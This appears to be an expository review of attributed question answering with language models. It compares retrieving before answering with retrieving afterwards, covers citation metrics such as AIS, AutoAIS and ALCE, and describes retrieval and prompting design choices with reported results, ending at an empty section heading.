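# Attributed question answering with language models: retrieving before answering and retrieving after

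## What an attributed answer is and the two orders of producing one

Attributed question answering is the task of answering a question and pointing to a passage that supports the answer. Researchers took it up once people began to look things up with large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. These models write just as fluently when their facts are wrong, so a pointer is useful because it lets readers check the answer against the passage instead of having to trust it or run a search. By 2023, Bing Chat and Perplexity were already returning links to web pages with their answers (Gao, Yen and colleagues, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, 2023).

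A system can produce an attributed answer in two orders. In retrieve-then-read, it searches a collection using only the question, and the model writes its answer from the retrieved passages. In post-hoc retrieval, the model answers first, and the system then uses that answer to search for evidence. The order matters because evidence can influence the answer only if the system retrieves it before the model writes.

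Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, gave the task a compact definition. They start from a fixed collection C of units that a system may cite, for instance every paragraph in a snapshot of Wikipedia. Each member c is an identifier, and text(c) is the paragraph behind it. A system g takes a question x and returns a pair:

g(x) = (a, c)

Here a is the answer, a string of text, and c is the pointer. In the paper's example, x is a question about the order of the Netflix Marvel shows, a is a list of six titles, and c points to a Wikipedia paragraph that gives the dates of each series.

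A question can have many correct pairs of answer and supporting paragraph, because several paragraphs may support the same answer and more than one answer may be defensible. An answer key with one entry per question therefore marks some good pairs wrong, which is one reason Bohnet and colleagues rely on human raters.

For longer answers, Gao, Yen and colleagues split the text into statements, usually sentences, and give each statement its own list of at most three passages. In *An Evaluation Framework for Attributed Information Retrieval using Large Language Models*, Djeddal, Erbacher and colleagues (2024) write the result as {(a₁, C₁), (a₂, C₂), …, (aₙ, Cₙ)}, where each Cᵢ is the set of passages cited for sentence aᵢ.

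### True, supported, caused

The definition requires the passage to support the answer, but it doesn't require the answer to be true. Bohnet and colleagues deliberately left truth out because it is hard to judge for all but the simplest questions, and a reader who can see the source can decide how far to trust it. In their human evaluation, AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources), raters judge whether "according to this source, the statement" holds, so an out-of-date page can support an out-of-date answer.

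A true answer can also come with a citation that does not support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two documents. One contains the fact that Berlin is the capital, and the other is about Berlin's nightlife. A system could correctly answer "Berlin" but cite the nightlife document.

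When the model cites the right document, it may have read the answer there, or it may have learned "Berlin" in training and attached a document that happened to agree. A citation is faithful if the model actually used the passage it cites. Comparing the answer with the passage can't establish this, because the output is the same in both cases.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, describe this split as one between corroborative sources, which support a model's output, and contributive sources, which influenced it. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, any decent fact sheet corroborates the figure. The contributive sources are the training texts that led the model to produce it, and they may be texts nobody would think of citing.

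### Finding passages, and answering without them

Both orders need a search engine for passages, and there are two main kinds. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Its usual formula is BM25, short for "Best Matching 25", which *MultiReQA* (2020) sets out as follows:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(qᵢ) · f(qᵢ, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(qᵢ, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl) ]

The sum runs over the words qᵢ of the query Q. The term f(qᵢ, D) is the number of times qᵢ occurs in document D, |D| is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is large for a word that few documents contain and close to zero for a word that most contain.

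The constant k₁ controls how quickly a word's contribution to the score levels off as the word repeats. With k₁ = 0.9 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, two by about 1.3, and ten by only about 1.7. The constant b controls how strongly the formula penalizes long documents. An inverted index, which maps each word to the documents that contain it, makes these scores fast to compute. It also lets a system check before searching whether a word occurs in the collection and how rare it is, a check that *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) uses.

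Dense retrieval tries to compare meanings instead. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), one neural network turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers, and another does the same for the question. A passage's score is the dot product of the two lists. The system computes the lists for all 21 million passages (100 words each, from Wikipedia) in advance, so for a new question it only has to compute one list and find the passages with the highest scores. Training raises the score of the passage that answers a question relative to passages that do not, including one found by keyword search that shares the question's words.

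Dense retrieval handles paraphrase better than word matching does. It can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about the "villain" Sauron, which would be hard to find by matching words. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found that dense retrieval returned a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%. SQuAD's annotators had written their questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words. Dense retrieval can also fail on rare names. When asked who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, it returned a page on a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl.

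Recent work on search agents (models that search repeatedly and read as they go) suggests that keyword search is still useful. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) used a benchmark of 830 hard questions over long documents. Their agent, using GPT-5 and BM25, answered 74.6% correctly. An earlier GPT-5 agent answered 58.3% correctly with BM25, and another answered 73.0% with a dense retriever. Some of the gain came from deeper result lists and better tools for browsing them. Tuning BM25 also mattered. Hsu, Yang and Lin set k₁ to 25, where Karpukhin and colleagues had used 0.9. At 25, ten occurrences of a word count more than seven times as much as one, which makes sense for documents that average 5,000 words.

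*SAGE* (2026) found that BM25 consistently outperformed dense retrievers on long documents. It suggests that that benchmark originally favoured dense retrieval because the dense index covered only the first 4,096 tokens (word pieces) of each document, where the answers tended to be.

A model can also answer without searching, using only what it learned in training. Post-hoc retrieval begins with such a closed-book answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how good these answers can be. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the text that precedes it in the article, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed.

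GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed. Recall failed most often on obscure facts, which are presumably the ones people most need to look up.

### One question through both orders

Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate the retrieval step of retrieve-then-read by showing what two kinds of search returned when the query was the question itself, "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?" BM25 ranked first a passage about British Cycling that mentions England and Ireland several times and contains "body" in the phrase "governing body". Dense retrieval returned a passage from the article on the Irish Sea, although the passage does not contain the phrase "body of water".

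Next the model receives the question with the passages. It can use the dense result to write "the Irish Sea" and return a pointer to that passage. A strict rater might still hesitate, because the passage covers traffic between Great Britain and Ireland and the channels at either end of the sea but doesn't state outright that the sea lies between the two. If the model has only the cycling passage, it can either decline to answer or answer from memory without a good passage to cite.

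In post-hoc retrieval, the model answers "the Irish Sea" from memory, having seen only the question. The system of Bohnet and colleagues then joins question and answer into one query, "What is the body of water between England and Ireland? the Irish Sea", and retrieves up to 50 passages. A passage that introduces the Irish Sea as a body of water separating Ireland from Great Britain matches this query on "Irish" and "Sea" as well as on the words of the question, so even keyword search has a good chance of finding it. From the retrieved passages, the system picks the highest-scoring one that contains the answer string, which rules out the cycling passage. The output is again the answer with a pointer.

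The answer helped the search here because it was right. If the model had written "the English Channel", the query would have included the mistake and the search would have favoured passages about the English Channel. One of them would have passed the string test and become the citation. This basic pipeline doesn't use the evidence to correct the answer.

### Two choices behind the word "post-hoc"

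Besides choosing whether to search before or after the model answers, a designer has to choose whether to attach citations while the model writes or in a later step. The two choices are separate, and three of the four combinations work with an ordinary search.

| | The model cites as it writes | A later step attaches the citations |
|---|---|---|
| **The model reads evidence before answering** | Gao, Yen and colleagues: numbered passages go into the prompt, and the model puts their numbers after each sentence | A design that Wallat and colleagues describe: the model reads passages and writes a plain draft, then a second search finds a source for each statement |
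| **The search for evidence follows the answer** | Not possible with an ordinary search: there is nothing yet to cite | Bohnet and colleagues: the model answers from memory, then question and answer together form the query |

Some systems do not fit this scheme neatly. Gao, Yen and colleagues also tested a system that writes a closed-book answer, then matches each sentence to the best of 100 passages retrieved using only the question. The passages are retrieved before the answer is written, but the model never reads them, so the system in effect belongs with post-hoc retrieval. In another of their variants, the model searches while writing the answer.

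The word "post-hoc" is more confusing because researchers use it for both choices. Bohnet and colleagues use it to describe the search. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, define it by when citations are added. Their "P-Cite" class therefore includes both RARR, which searches after the text is written, and CiteFix, which corrects citations in the output of a retrieve-first system. *C²-Cite* (2026) applies the word to methods that trace sources from a model's internal signals after it has written a response, with no mention of a search. So a result about "post-hoc" systems may concern models that answered from memory or models that had the evidence while writing. Two terms separate these meanings: post-hoc retrieval is searching after the answer is written, and post-hoc citation is adding citations to a finished draft, however it was produced.

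Two further routes need no search of a large collection. If the evidence is one long document that fits in the prompt, the model can read it whole and cite its paragraphs directly. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, studied this case with scientific papers, contracts and government reports. (They have a "post-hoc" variant too, in which the model reads the document, answers, and leaves a search tool to pick out the supporting paragraphs. In the table that is the upper right cell.)

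The other route is for the model to name a source from memory. Wallat and colleagues recall that early versions of ChatGPT often did this badly, giving invented titles and dead links. Bohnet and colleagues built a more controlled version by training a model to write an answer and a Wikipedia address, then using BM25 to pick a paragraph from that page. This comes as close as any method to filling the empty cell, since the model names the source as it answers and the system fetches the text later.

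Retrieving before writing is the most common approach. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers. Among the approaches that draw on outside evidence, 58% retrieve it before writing, 18% retrieve it after, 4% search for it during writing, and 20% use evidence the user has put in the prompt.

### Where the two orders came from

Retrieve-then-read comes from open-domain question answering, the older task of answering factual questions from a large text collection. Early systems had many components. Once models became good at finding an answer inside a given passage, researchers could reduce the design to two stages, a retriever that selects a few passages and a reader that extracts the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues credit this simplification to work from 2017. These readers copied their answers word for word from a passage, so every answer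 had an obvious source. Language models that compose their own sentences produce answers without an obvious source, and citations are an attempt to provide one.

Post-hoc retrieval comes from fact-checking and text revision, where the claim exists before anyone looks for evidence. In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) applied existing workflows for checking and correcting people's claims to the output of language models. They mostly avoid the term "fact-checking" for their own work because a source can support a claim and still be wrong. Like fact-checking, their method can start from any finished text, so it works on the output of a model that cannot search or cite.

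## Measuring whether the citations support the answer

The most direct way to check a citation is to have people read it. Bohnet and colleagues showed raters a question, a system's answer and the paragraph it cited, and asked two questions from the AIS guidelines, which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues had drawn up in 2021. Can the rater interpret all of the information in the answer? And does the source document fully support all of it? The answer counts as attributable only if the rater says yes to both. The first question is there because nobody can check a statement without knowing what it claims. ("He did, in 1998" is no use until one knows who he is and what he did.)

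Five trained raters judged each answer. A system's AIS score is the share of test questions for which most raters found the answer attributable. With 1,000 questions, that means 5,000 ratings per system, which is too slow and expensive for developers who want to compare many variants.

AutoAIS, which Gao, Dai and colleagues introduced with RARR, replaces the raters with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another. Bohnet and colleagues used a language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on labelled pairs of texts. It takes the cited paragraph, the question and the answer as input and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the citation passes if the score is 0.5 or higher.

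### Citation recall and precision

A short answer with one citation needs only one judgment of whether the citation supports it. In a longer answer, some sentences may lack support and some citations may be useless, and a single score would not distinguish these problems. Gao, Yen and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), scores them separately.

Let φ(p, s) be 1 if the entailment model judges that text p supports sentence s, and 0 otherwise. Let Cᵢ be the set of passages cited for sentence sᵢ. Then:

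recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1; otherwise 0

The answer's citation recall is the average of its sentences' recall scores. Because the model takes the cited passages as one text, two passages can jointly support a sentence that neither supports alone.

Precision applies to each citation. A citation c is "irrelevant" to sᵢ if it can't support the sentence by itself and the other citations can support it without c:

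φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(sᵢ) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The answer's citation precision is the average over all its citations. Suppose an answer has three sentences and cites four passages:

| Sentence | Cited passages | What the passages do | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passage 1 | Supports the sentence | 1 | 1 |
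| 2 | Passages 2 and 3 | Passage 2 is enough, and passage 3 adds nothing | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | Passage 4 | Does not support the sentence | 0 | 0 |

Recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/4. If passage 3 had fully supported sentence 2 by itself, it would have counted as precise even though the sentence didn't need it. Gao, Yen and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite more than one source for an important claim, and readers may welcome the extra sources.

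The rule goes wrong when a passage gives partial support. Suppose passage 3 confirms half of sentence 2, while passage 2 confirms all of it. The entailment model outputs only yes or no, so passage 3 fails the test on its own and the rule marks it irrelevant. The human raters in the same project could choose "partially supports", which earns credit when the sentence has full support. The raters would put precision at 3/4.

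Some evaluations give partial credit for partial support. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search systems, did this in 2024 for systems that answer with citations. In the scheme described by Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, full support earns 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision is the total divided by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. If an answer has one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one with no citation, its precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

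To save money, the organisers judged only the first passage cited for each sentence. In the table above, they would not have judged passage 3, and both scores would have been 2/3.

The name AutoAIS also covers more than one calculation. For RARR, Gao, Dai and colleagues scored each sentence against every piece of evidence separately, kept the highest probability and averaged over sentences:

Attr(y, A) = average over sentences s in y of [ max over snippets e in A of NLI(e, s) ]

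In this formula, y is the text, A is its set of evidence snippets, and NLI(e, s) is the entailment model's probability that e supports s. A sentence that needs two snippets together to support it can get a perfect score from ALCE and a low score from this formula. Scores are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different versions of the metric, even when they call it by the same name.

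### How far to trust the automatic scores

Automatic scores are much more reliable for comparing systems than for judging single answers. Across the systems that Bohnet and colleagues tested, AutoAIS and human AIS scores had a correlation of 0.96. When they compared the scores question by question within a system, the correlation was much lower and varied more. The correlation across systems can be higher because wrong passes and wrong failures can largely cancel out when scores are averaged over many questions.

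The classifier's errors stop cancelling out once a system uses AutoAIS to choose its output. Bohnet and colleagues also built versions that retrieved 50 passages and cited the one with the highest AutoAIS score. Human raters scored these systems lower than their AutoAIS scores would normally predict. With 50 candidates, the highest-scoring passage is often one that the classifier overrates.

Gao, Yen and colleagues found a similar gap when they sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, automatic recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9, but recall as judged by people rose only from 74.7 to 79.3, so only about half of the apparent gain was real. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, most of the gain was real, with automatic recall rising 10.2 points and human-judged recall rising 8.9. Bohnet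 and colleagues sensibly conclude that a metric used inside a system should not also be used to evaluate it.

ALCE's individual judgements matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Raters accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant. Gao, Yen and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to recognise partial support.

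These checks covered only a few datasets, and good results on one may not carry over to another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human labels. It used AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing scores 0.5. A widely available entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual answers but 0.53 on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are word by word and isn't trained on entailment, scored 0.69 on the short answers and 0.91 on the long ones.

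Evidence length is a plausible cause of the difference in the entailment model's accuracy between the two datasets. The evidence averaged 103 words in the first dataset and 321 in the second, and the same model did well (0.80) on another set of long answers that cited only short quotes. But its accuracy still differed between datasets when Ding and colleagues matched the length of the evidence, so length can't be the only cause.

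The failure also doesn't show that entailment models in general are unreliable. The model that failed was not the 11-billion-parameter one used in ALCE, and MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents, scored 0.85 on the same long answers. On ExpertQA, though, none of the eight scored above 0.62. Ding and colleagues did not test whether such errors would change how whole systems rank.

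A model can also have high accuracy and still be poor at judging support. Buchmann and colleagues labelled responses from three datasets and tested three models on them. On summaries of government reports, AttrScore agreed with the human labels 76% of the time. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, was 52%, so it could barely tell the two apart. They used MiniCheck for one dataset and the ALCE model for the other two.

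### Language models as judges

Many evaluations now use a general-purpose language model to judge whether a passage supports a sentence. For TREC, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 submissions to 36 questions. When the human judges worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o, out of three options, 56% of the time. When they could see GPT-4o's label first, agreement rose to 72%. That increase is weak evidence that GPT-4o judges support accurately, because people tend to accept a suggestion unless it is plainly wrong, and the two conditions covered different questions.

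The rankings of the submissions agreed much more closely than the individual labels did, with a Kendall's tau (a correlation between two rankings) above 0.79. Bohnet and colleagues found the same pattern with AutoAIS.

The human labels were not fully reliable either. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the first judge disagreed. Among the cases judged from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first judge 31%. Some of the original judges had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. In one case, a judge chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing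 or overlooking the end of a sentence.

Newer models perform more consistently than the small classifiers but still need checking. Ding and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on four of their datasets and got AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.92, with no collapse on long answers. Running the model cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and 15% of its attempts produced no usable score.

They also had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 examples. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that either is right. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), which uses "faithfulness" to mean support, adds that a majority vote among disagreeing judges doesn't help, because there are still no correct labels to check the vote against.

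The remedy in both papers is to label some examples by hand. Ding and colleagues recommend taking them from the dataset under test and choosing the judge that does best on them. Choosing the judge with the best average on other datasets gave an AUROC 0.17 lower than the best choice. The sample need not be huge. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), the researchers labelled 200 statements themselves, and their judge, a Qwen3 model, matched them 81% of the time on citation F1, which combines recall and precision.

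A better judge may also need more than the cited passage. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, point out that a sentence about inertia gets full marks for citing a science-fiction film script that happens to support it, even if the system had also retrieved a physics book. A citation that supports half a sentence can score zero, even if no better passage was available. Some sentences have nothing to cite, such as one in their examples that concludes from earlier sentences in the answer that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories.

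Xu and colleagues therefore gave raters the question, the whole answer and all the retrieved passages. The raters first identified the source of each statement, attributing 87% to the retrieved passages and 9% to earlier parts of the answer. For statements based on the passages, they suggested changes to the citations and rated the citations from 1 to 5. For individual statements, AutoAIS recall correlated at 0.409 with these ratings, while a metric that gave GPT-4o the same wider context reached 0.731. Two older metrics that also ran on GPT-4o reached about 0.45 and 0.61, so using a stronger model explains at most part of the gain.

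The comparison is a little unfair to AutoAIS because the raters had instructions to consider redundancy and the credibility of sources, which an entailment model isn't designed to measure. But it does show that supporting a sentence and being a good citation are different standards.

### Why support is not enough

A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying. Gao, Yen and colleagues tested this on ASQA by returning the top search result as the answer and citing it, which scored 99.4 on both recall and precision. Returning only the first two sentences of that passage scored 98.7 on both. ChatGPT, writing an answer from five passages, had a recall of 73.6.

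ALCE also measures correctness and fluency, which exposes these tricks. On ASQA, correctness is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the response, so it also measures coverage. For example, a complete answer to when the US broke away from England must include both the declaration of independence in 1776 and the treaty of 1783. The two-sentence extract scored 18.9 on this measure, while ChatGPT scored 40.4.

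Copying the whole passage scored 35.1, close to ChatGPT's score. The copying showed up in the fluency score, which was 20.8 against ChatGPT's 66.6, largely because the passage was much longer than a human answer. The fluency measure is sensitive to length and style, so it is a fairly weak safeguard against rewarding copied text.

ALCE tests coverage differently for other kinds of question. When the answer is a list, it checks the items against a reference list and gives full recall for five correct items, since users often want only a few examples. For ELI5, a language model extracts three claims from a reference answer, and the entailment model checks whether the response contains them. That check agreed with human labels 80% of the time, so the correctness score shares some of the citation score's uncertainty.

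Neither correctness nor support can substitute for the other as a measure. Across the systems Bohnet and colleagues tested, exact-match accuracy (whether the answer is the same string as the reference answer) had a correlation of only 0.45 with human AIS. The correlation was low partly because exact match rejected answers that were worded differently from the reference or were more up to date than it.

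Another shortcut is to compare a system's citations with a list of correct ones. Schreieder and colleagues note that this depends on the list being complete and doesn't test whether the cited source supports the claim.

Under ALCE's formula, a sentence such as "I cannot find an answer in these documents" has no citation and gets a recall of 0, so abstaining lowers a system's score. Buchmann and colleagues leave such responses out of the support score, but then a system could improve its score by declining every difficult question. They therefore also report Unanswerable F1, which combines the share of declined questions that were unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that the system declined.

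Human evaluations can have a similar problem. Bohnet and colleagues criticise an evaluation of GopherCite, an earlier system that cited web pages, because it kept only 115 of 307 questions after raters had skipped some items. The reported score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing why the raters skipped those items.

### Preservation, for systems that edit a draft

Systems that revise an existing draft have yet another way to cheat. An editor could delete the draft and paste in any retrieved document, which would then support itself perfectly. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore measure how much of the original survives. For a draft x and a revision y:

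Pres_Lev(x, y) = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0)

Lev(x, y) is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into y. Since a small edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, human raters also judge whether the revision completely keeps the draft's original intent (1) or not (0). The preservation score is the product of the two:

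Pres(x, y) = Pres_intent(x, y) · Pres_Lev(x, y)

The final score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation, which stays low if either is low:

F1_AP = 2 · Attr · Pres / (Attr + Pres)

One draft in their tests correctly named the head of an Indian pay commission but dated its report to 2016 instead of 2015, the year given in the evidence. RARR changed that one digit. The draft has 131 characters, so Pres_Lev is 1 − 1/131, or about 0.99. EFEC, an older editing system, reduced the draft to the single statement that the commission was created in 2014. The evidence fully supported that statement, but the raters gave it 0 for preservation because the rest of the draft was gone.

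The same thing happened across their test set of factual answers. EFEC would have ranked first on attribution alone, with a human attribution score of 48.3 after editing, compared with 43.4 for RARR. But its preservation score was only 10.4, compared with 83.1 for RARR, which lowered its F1_AP to 17.1, compared with RARR's 57.0.

An editor usually can't get a perfect score, because fixing a bad draft means changing it. When Gao, Dai and colleagues edited 30 of the drafts by hand until the evidence supported everything, their preservation score was 88%, which gives an F1_AP of 93.6. If a draft is entirely wrong, an editor that corrects it properly will score badly on preservation.

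## Building a system that retrieves first and cites as it writes

A retrieve-then-read system can cite only passages it has retrieved, so much of the design work concerns what the model gets to read. Saxena and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with and without retrieval on FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify. Retrieval raised its citation score, which combines precision and recall against a list of known sources, from 27% to 77%.

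Building such a system means splitting the collection into passages, retrieving some of them, often reranking those, deciding how many to show the model, and prompting it for an answer with citation marks. Some systems also generate several answers and keep the best one.

### Splitting the collection

For ALCE, Gao, Yen and colleagues used the 100-word passages of Karpukhin and colleagues. For the ELI5 questions, they split a filtered web crawl into 899 million more passages of that length. A person can check 100 words quickly, and a prompt can hold more short passages than long ones. Bing Chat cited whole web pages, so readers had to find the relevant sentence themselves.

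Cutting text into short passages can separate a sentence from the name or date it depends on. A passage that starts "She returned the following year" is hard to retrieve and, once cited, hard to check. ALCE partly fixes this by putting the page title before each passage, both in the prompt and when the entailment model checks a citation. Bohnet and colleagues instead used Wikipedia's own paragraphs, which vary in length but break where the editors chose.

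### Retrieving and reranking

To measure the retriever's effect, Gao, Yen and colleagues replaced the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues with GTR, a later and larger one, and kept ChatGPT, the prompt and the number of passages (five) the same. On ASQA, the share of expected answers found in the top five passages rose from 51.5% to 56.8%. Correctness rose from 36.1 to 40.4, and citation recall from 65.0 to 73.6.

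Bohnet and colleagues found a larger gap between dense and keyword search. As the reader, they used Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a 3-billion-parameter model that encodes each passage separately with the question, then uses all of them to write a short answer. Human raters judged 65.5% of answers attributable with the best dense setup and 48.5% with the best keyword setup.

That 17-point gap reflects more than the choice of retriever, because the dense system read one passage per question and the keyword system read 50. The gap was 14.8 points when both read 50 and could cite any of them, and 39.5 points (65.5 against 26.0) when both read only one. BM25 often ranked a useful passage in its top 50 but seldom first, so a system that relies on it has to show the model more passages or rerank them.

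Tuning on Natural Questions explains only a small part of the dense retriever's lead. GTR as published scored 60.0 when the reader saw 50 passages, and tuning raised this to 63.3. A builder with no training questions could therefore expect most of the benefit, at least for short factual queries like these. Hsu, Yang and Lin found that a well-tuned BM25 can compete with dense retrievers on long documents.

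A reranker reorders the retrieved list, usually with a slower model that reads the question and a passage together. Such a model would take far too long to run over millions of passages but is practical for 50. Bohnet and colleagues' best retrieve-then-read system reranked GTR's top 50 passages.

Gao, Yen and colleagues estimated an upper limit on how much reranking could help. For each question, they used the answer key, which a real reranker would not have, to pick five of the top 100 passages that together contained as many of the expected answers as all 100 did. On ASQA, this raised the share of expected answers in the prompt from 56.8% to 78.4%, and ChatGPT's correctness from 40.4 to 48.9. On ELI5, its correctness rose from 12.0 to 21.3.

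Citation recall on ASQA, though, rose only from 73.6 to 74.5. One likely reason is that passages were selected for containing an answer string, and a passage can contain the right date without supporting a whole sentence about it.

A system can also choose which passage to cite by how well it supports the answer. When Bohnet and colleagues picked the cited passage by its AutoAIS score, human-judged AIS rose from 65.5 to 71.4. This requires running the entailment model on up to 50 passages for every question.

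### How many passages to show

Showing more passages makes it more likely that the answer is among them, but it also gives the system more ways to cite the wrong one. FiD doesn't write citations itself. In the experiments of Bohnet and colleagues, the system cited either the top-ranked passage or the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer string. With the tuned GTR retriever, the results were:

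| Passages the reader sees | Passages the system may cite | Exact match | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That one | 41.1 | 65.5 |
| 50 | Only the top-ranked one | 53.3 | 51.0 |
| 50 | Any of the 50 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

A system that reads many passages must be able to cite any of them. Reading 50 passages raised exact match by 12 points, but when the system still cited only the top passage, AIS fell to 51.0, presumably because many answers came from further down the list. Allowing it to cite any of the 50 brought AIS back to 63.3.

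Reading a single passage gave a slightly higher AIS score, but both figures have a standard error of 1.5, so the scores are roughly equal. AIS held up while exact match fell sharply, probably because a reader with one passage gives whatever answer that passage supports, which can be defensible without matching the key.

The reader's training also mattered. When reading one passage, a FiD model trained on one passage per question scored 58.7, compared with 65.5 for the model trained on 50. Perhaps this is because a single training passage often lacks the answer, which would teach the reader to answer from memory.

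Prompted models need far fewer than 50 passages. With ChatGPT on ASQA, Gao, Yen and colleagues found that going from one passage to three raised citation recall from 56.0 to 72.8, and going to five added less than a point. A ChatGPT version with a longer context window gained nothing from 20 passages, but going from five to 20 raised GPT-4's correctness from 41.3 to 44.4 and its citation recall from 68.5 to 73.0. The best number depends on the model, so it is worth measuring again whenever the model changes.

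### Prompting for citations

ALCE's basic prompt begins with two worked examples. Next come an instruction to write an accurate and concise answer from the documents and cite them, the numbered passages with their titles, and the question. The model writes its answer with passage numbers after each sentence.

The details of this prompt moderately affected ChatGPT's results on ASQA. A shorter instruction lowered citation recall from 73.6 to 69.6. Leaving out both worked examples lowered it to 69.3, although correctness rose slightly, from 40.4 to 41.9. One example worked about as well as two.

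Instruction training mattered far more. LLaMA-13B, which had none, reached a citation recall of 10.6, while Vicuna-13B, an instruction-trained version of it, reached 51.1 with the same number of passages. Gao, Yen and colleagues observed that the original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong passage or none. Researchers later fine-tuned models specifically to cite.

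### The prompting variants of 2023

Gao, Yen and colleagues also tried several more elaborate designs. ChatGPT's context window at the time held about 4,000 tokens, which is why some of them aim to squeeze in more evidence. These are the results on ASQA:

| What ChatGPT works from | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Summaries of ten passages | 43.3 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
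| Extracts from ten passages | 41.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Ten summaries, with the option to open full passages | 39.1 | 73.4 | 66.5 |
| Searches it makes while writing | 32.4 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Five full passages, best of four answers | 40.2 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

Summaries and extracts were about a sixth as long as the passages, so ten of them fitted easily. They improved correctness because they covered more of the expected answers. They also lost detail, and Gao, Yen and colleagues attribute the weaker citations to this loss. With Vicuna-13B, however, summaries raised citation recall slightly, as well as raising correctness from 31.9 to 43.2.

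Letting the model open the full text of a passage recovered most of the lost recall, but the gain in correctness disappeared. ChatGPT tended to open passage after passage without writing anything, so the researchers had to make it write a sentence after each check.

Letting the model search while it wrote did worst. The model could issue a query at any point, see the best match among the top 100 passages, and write a sentence from it. The passage was then removed from the prompt to save space. Gao, Yen and colleagues examined the outputs and concluded that it is hard to write a detailed query before reading anything.

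The method in the last row is often called reranking, but here the system ranks finished answers, not passages, by their automatic citation recall. This raised recall from 73.6 to 84.8 but required four times as much generation. Human ratings of this method showed that only about half of such a gain on ASQA is real.

These results describe models from 2023, and newer models are much better at basic citation. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave 18 newer models, up to GPT-5.2, around 20 short documents per question and asked for citations. When a single document held the answer, every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited it for more than 95% of the questions it answered correctly. The measure differs from ALCE's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, picking the right source from a short list is no longer the main difficulty, though questions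 that need several documents are still hard.

### Reasoning before the answer

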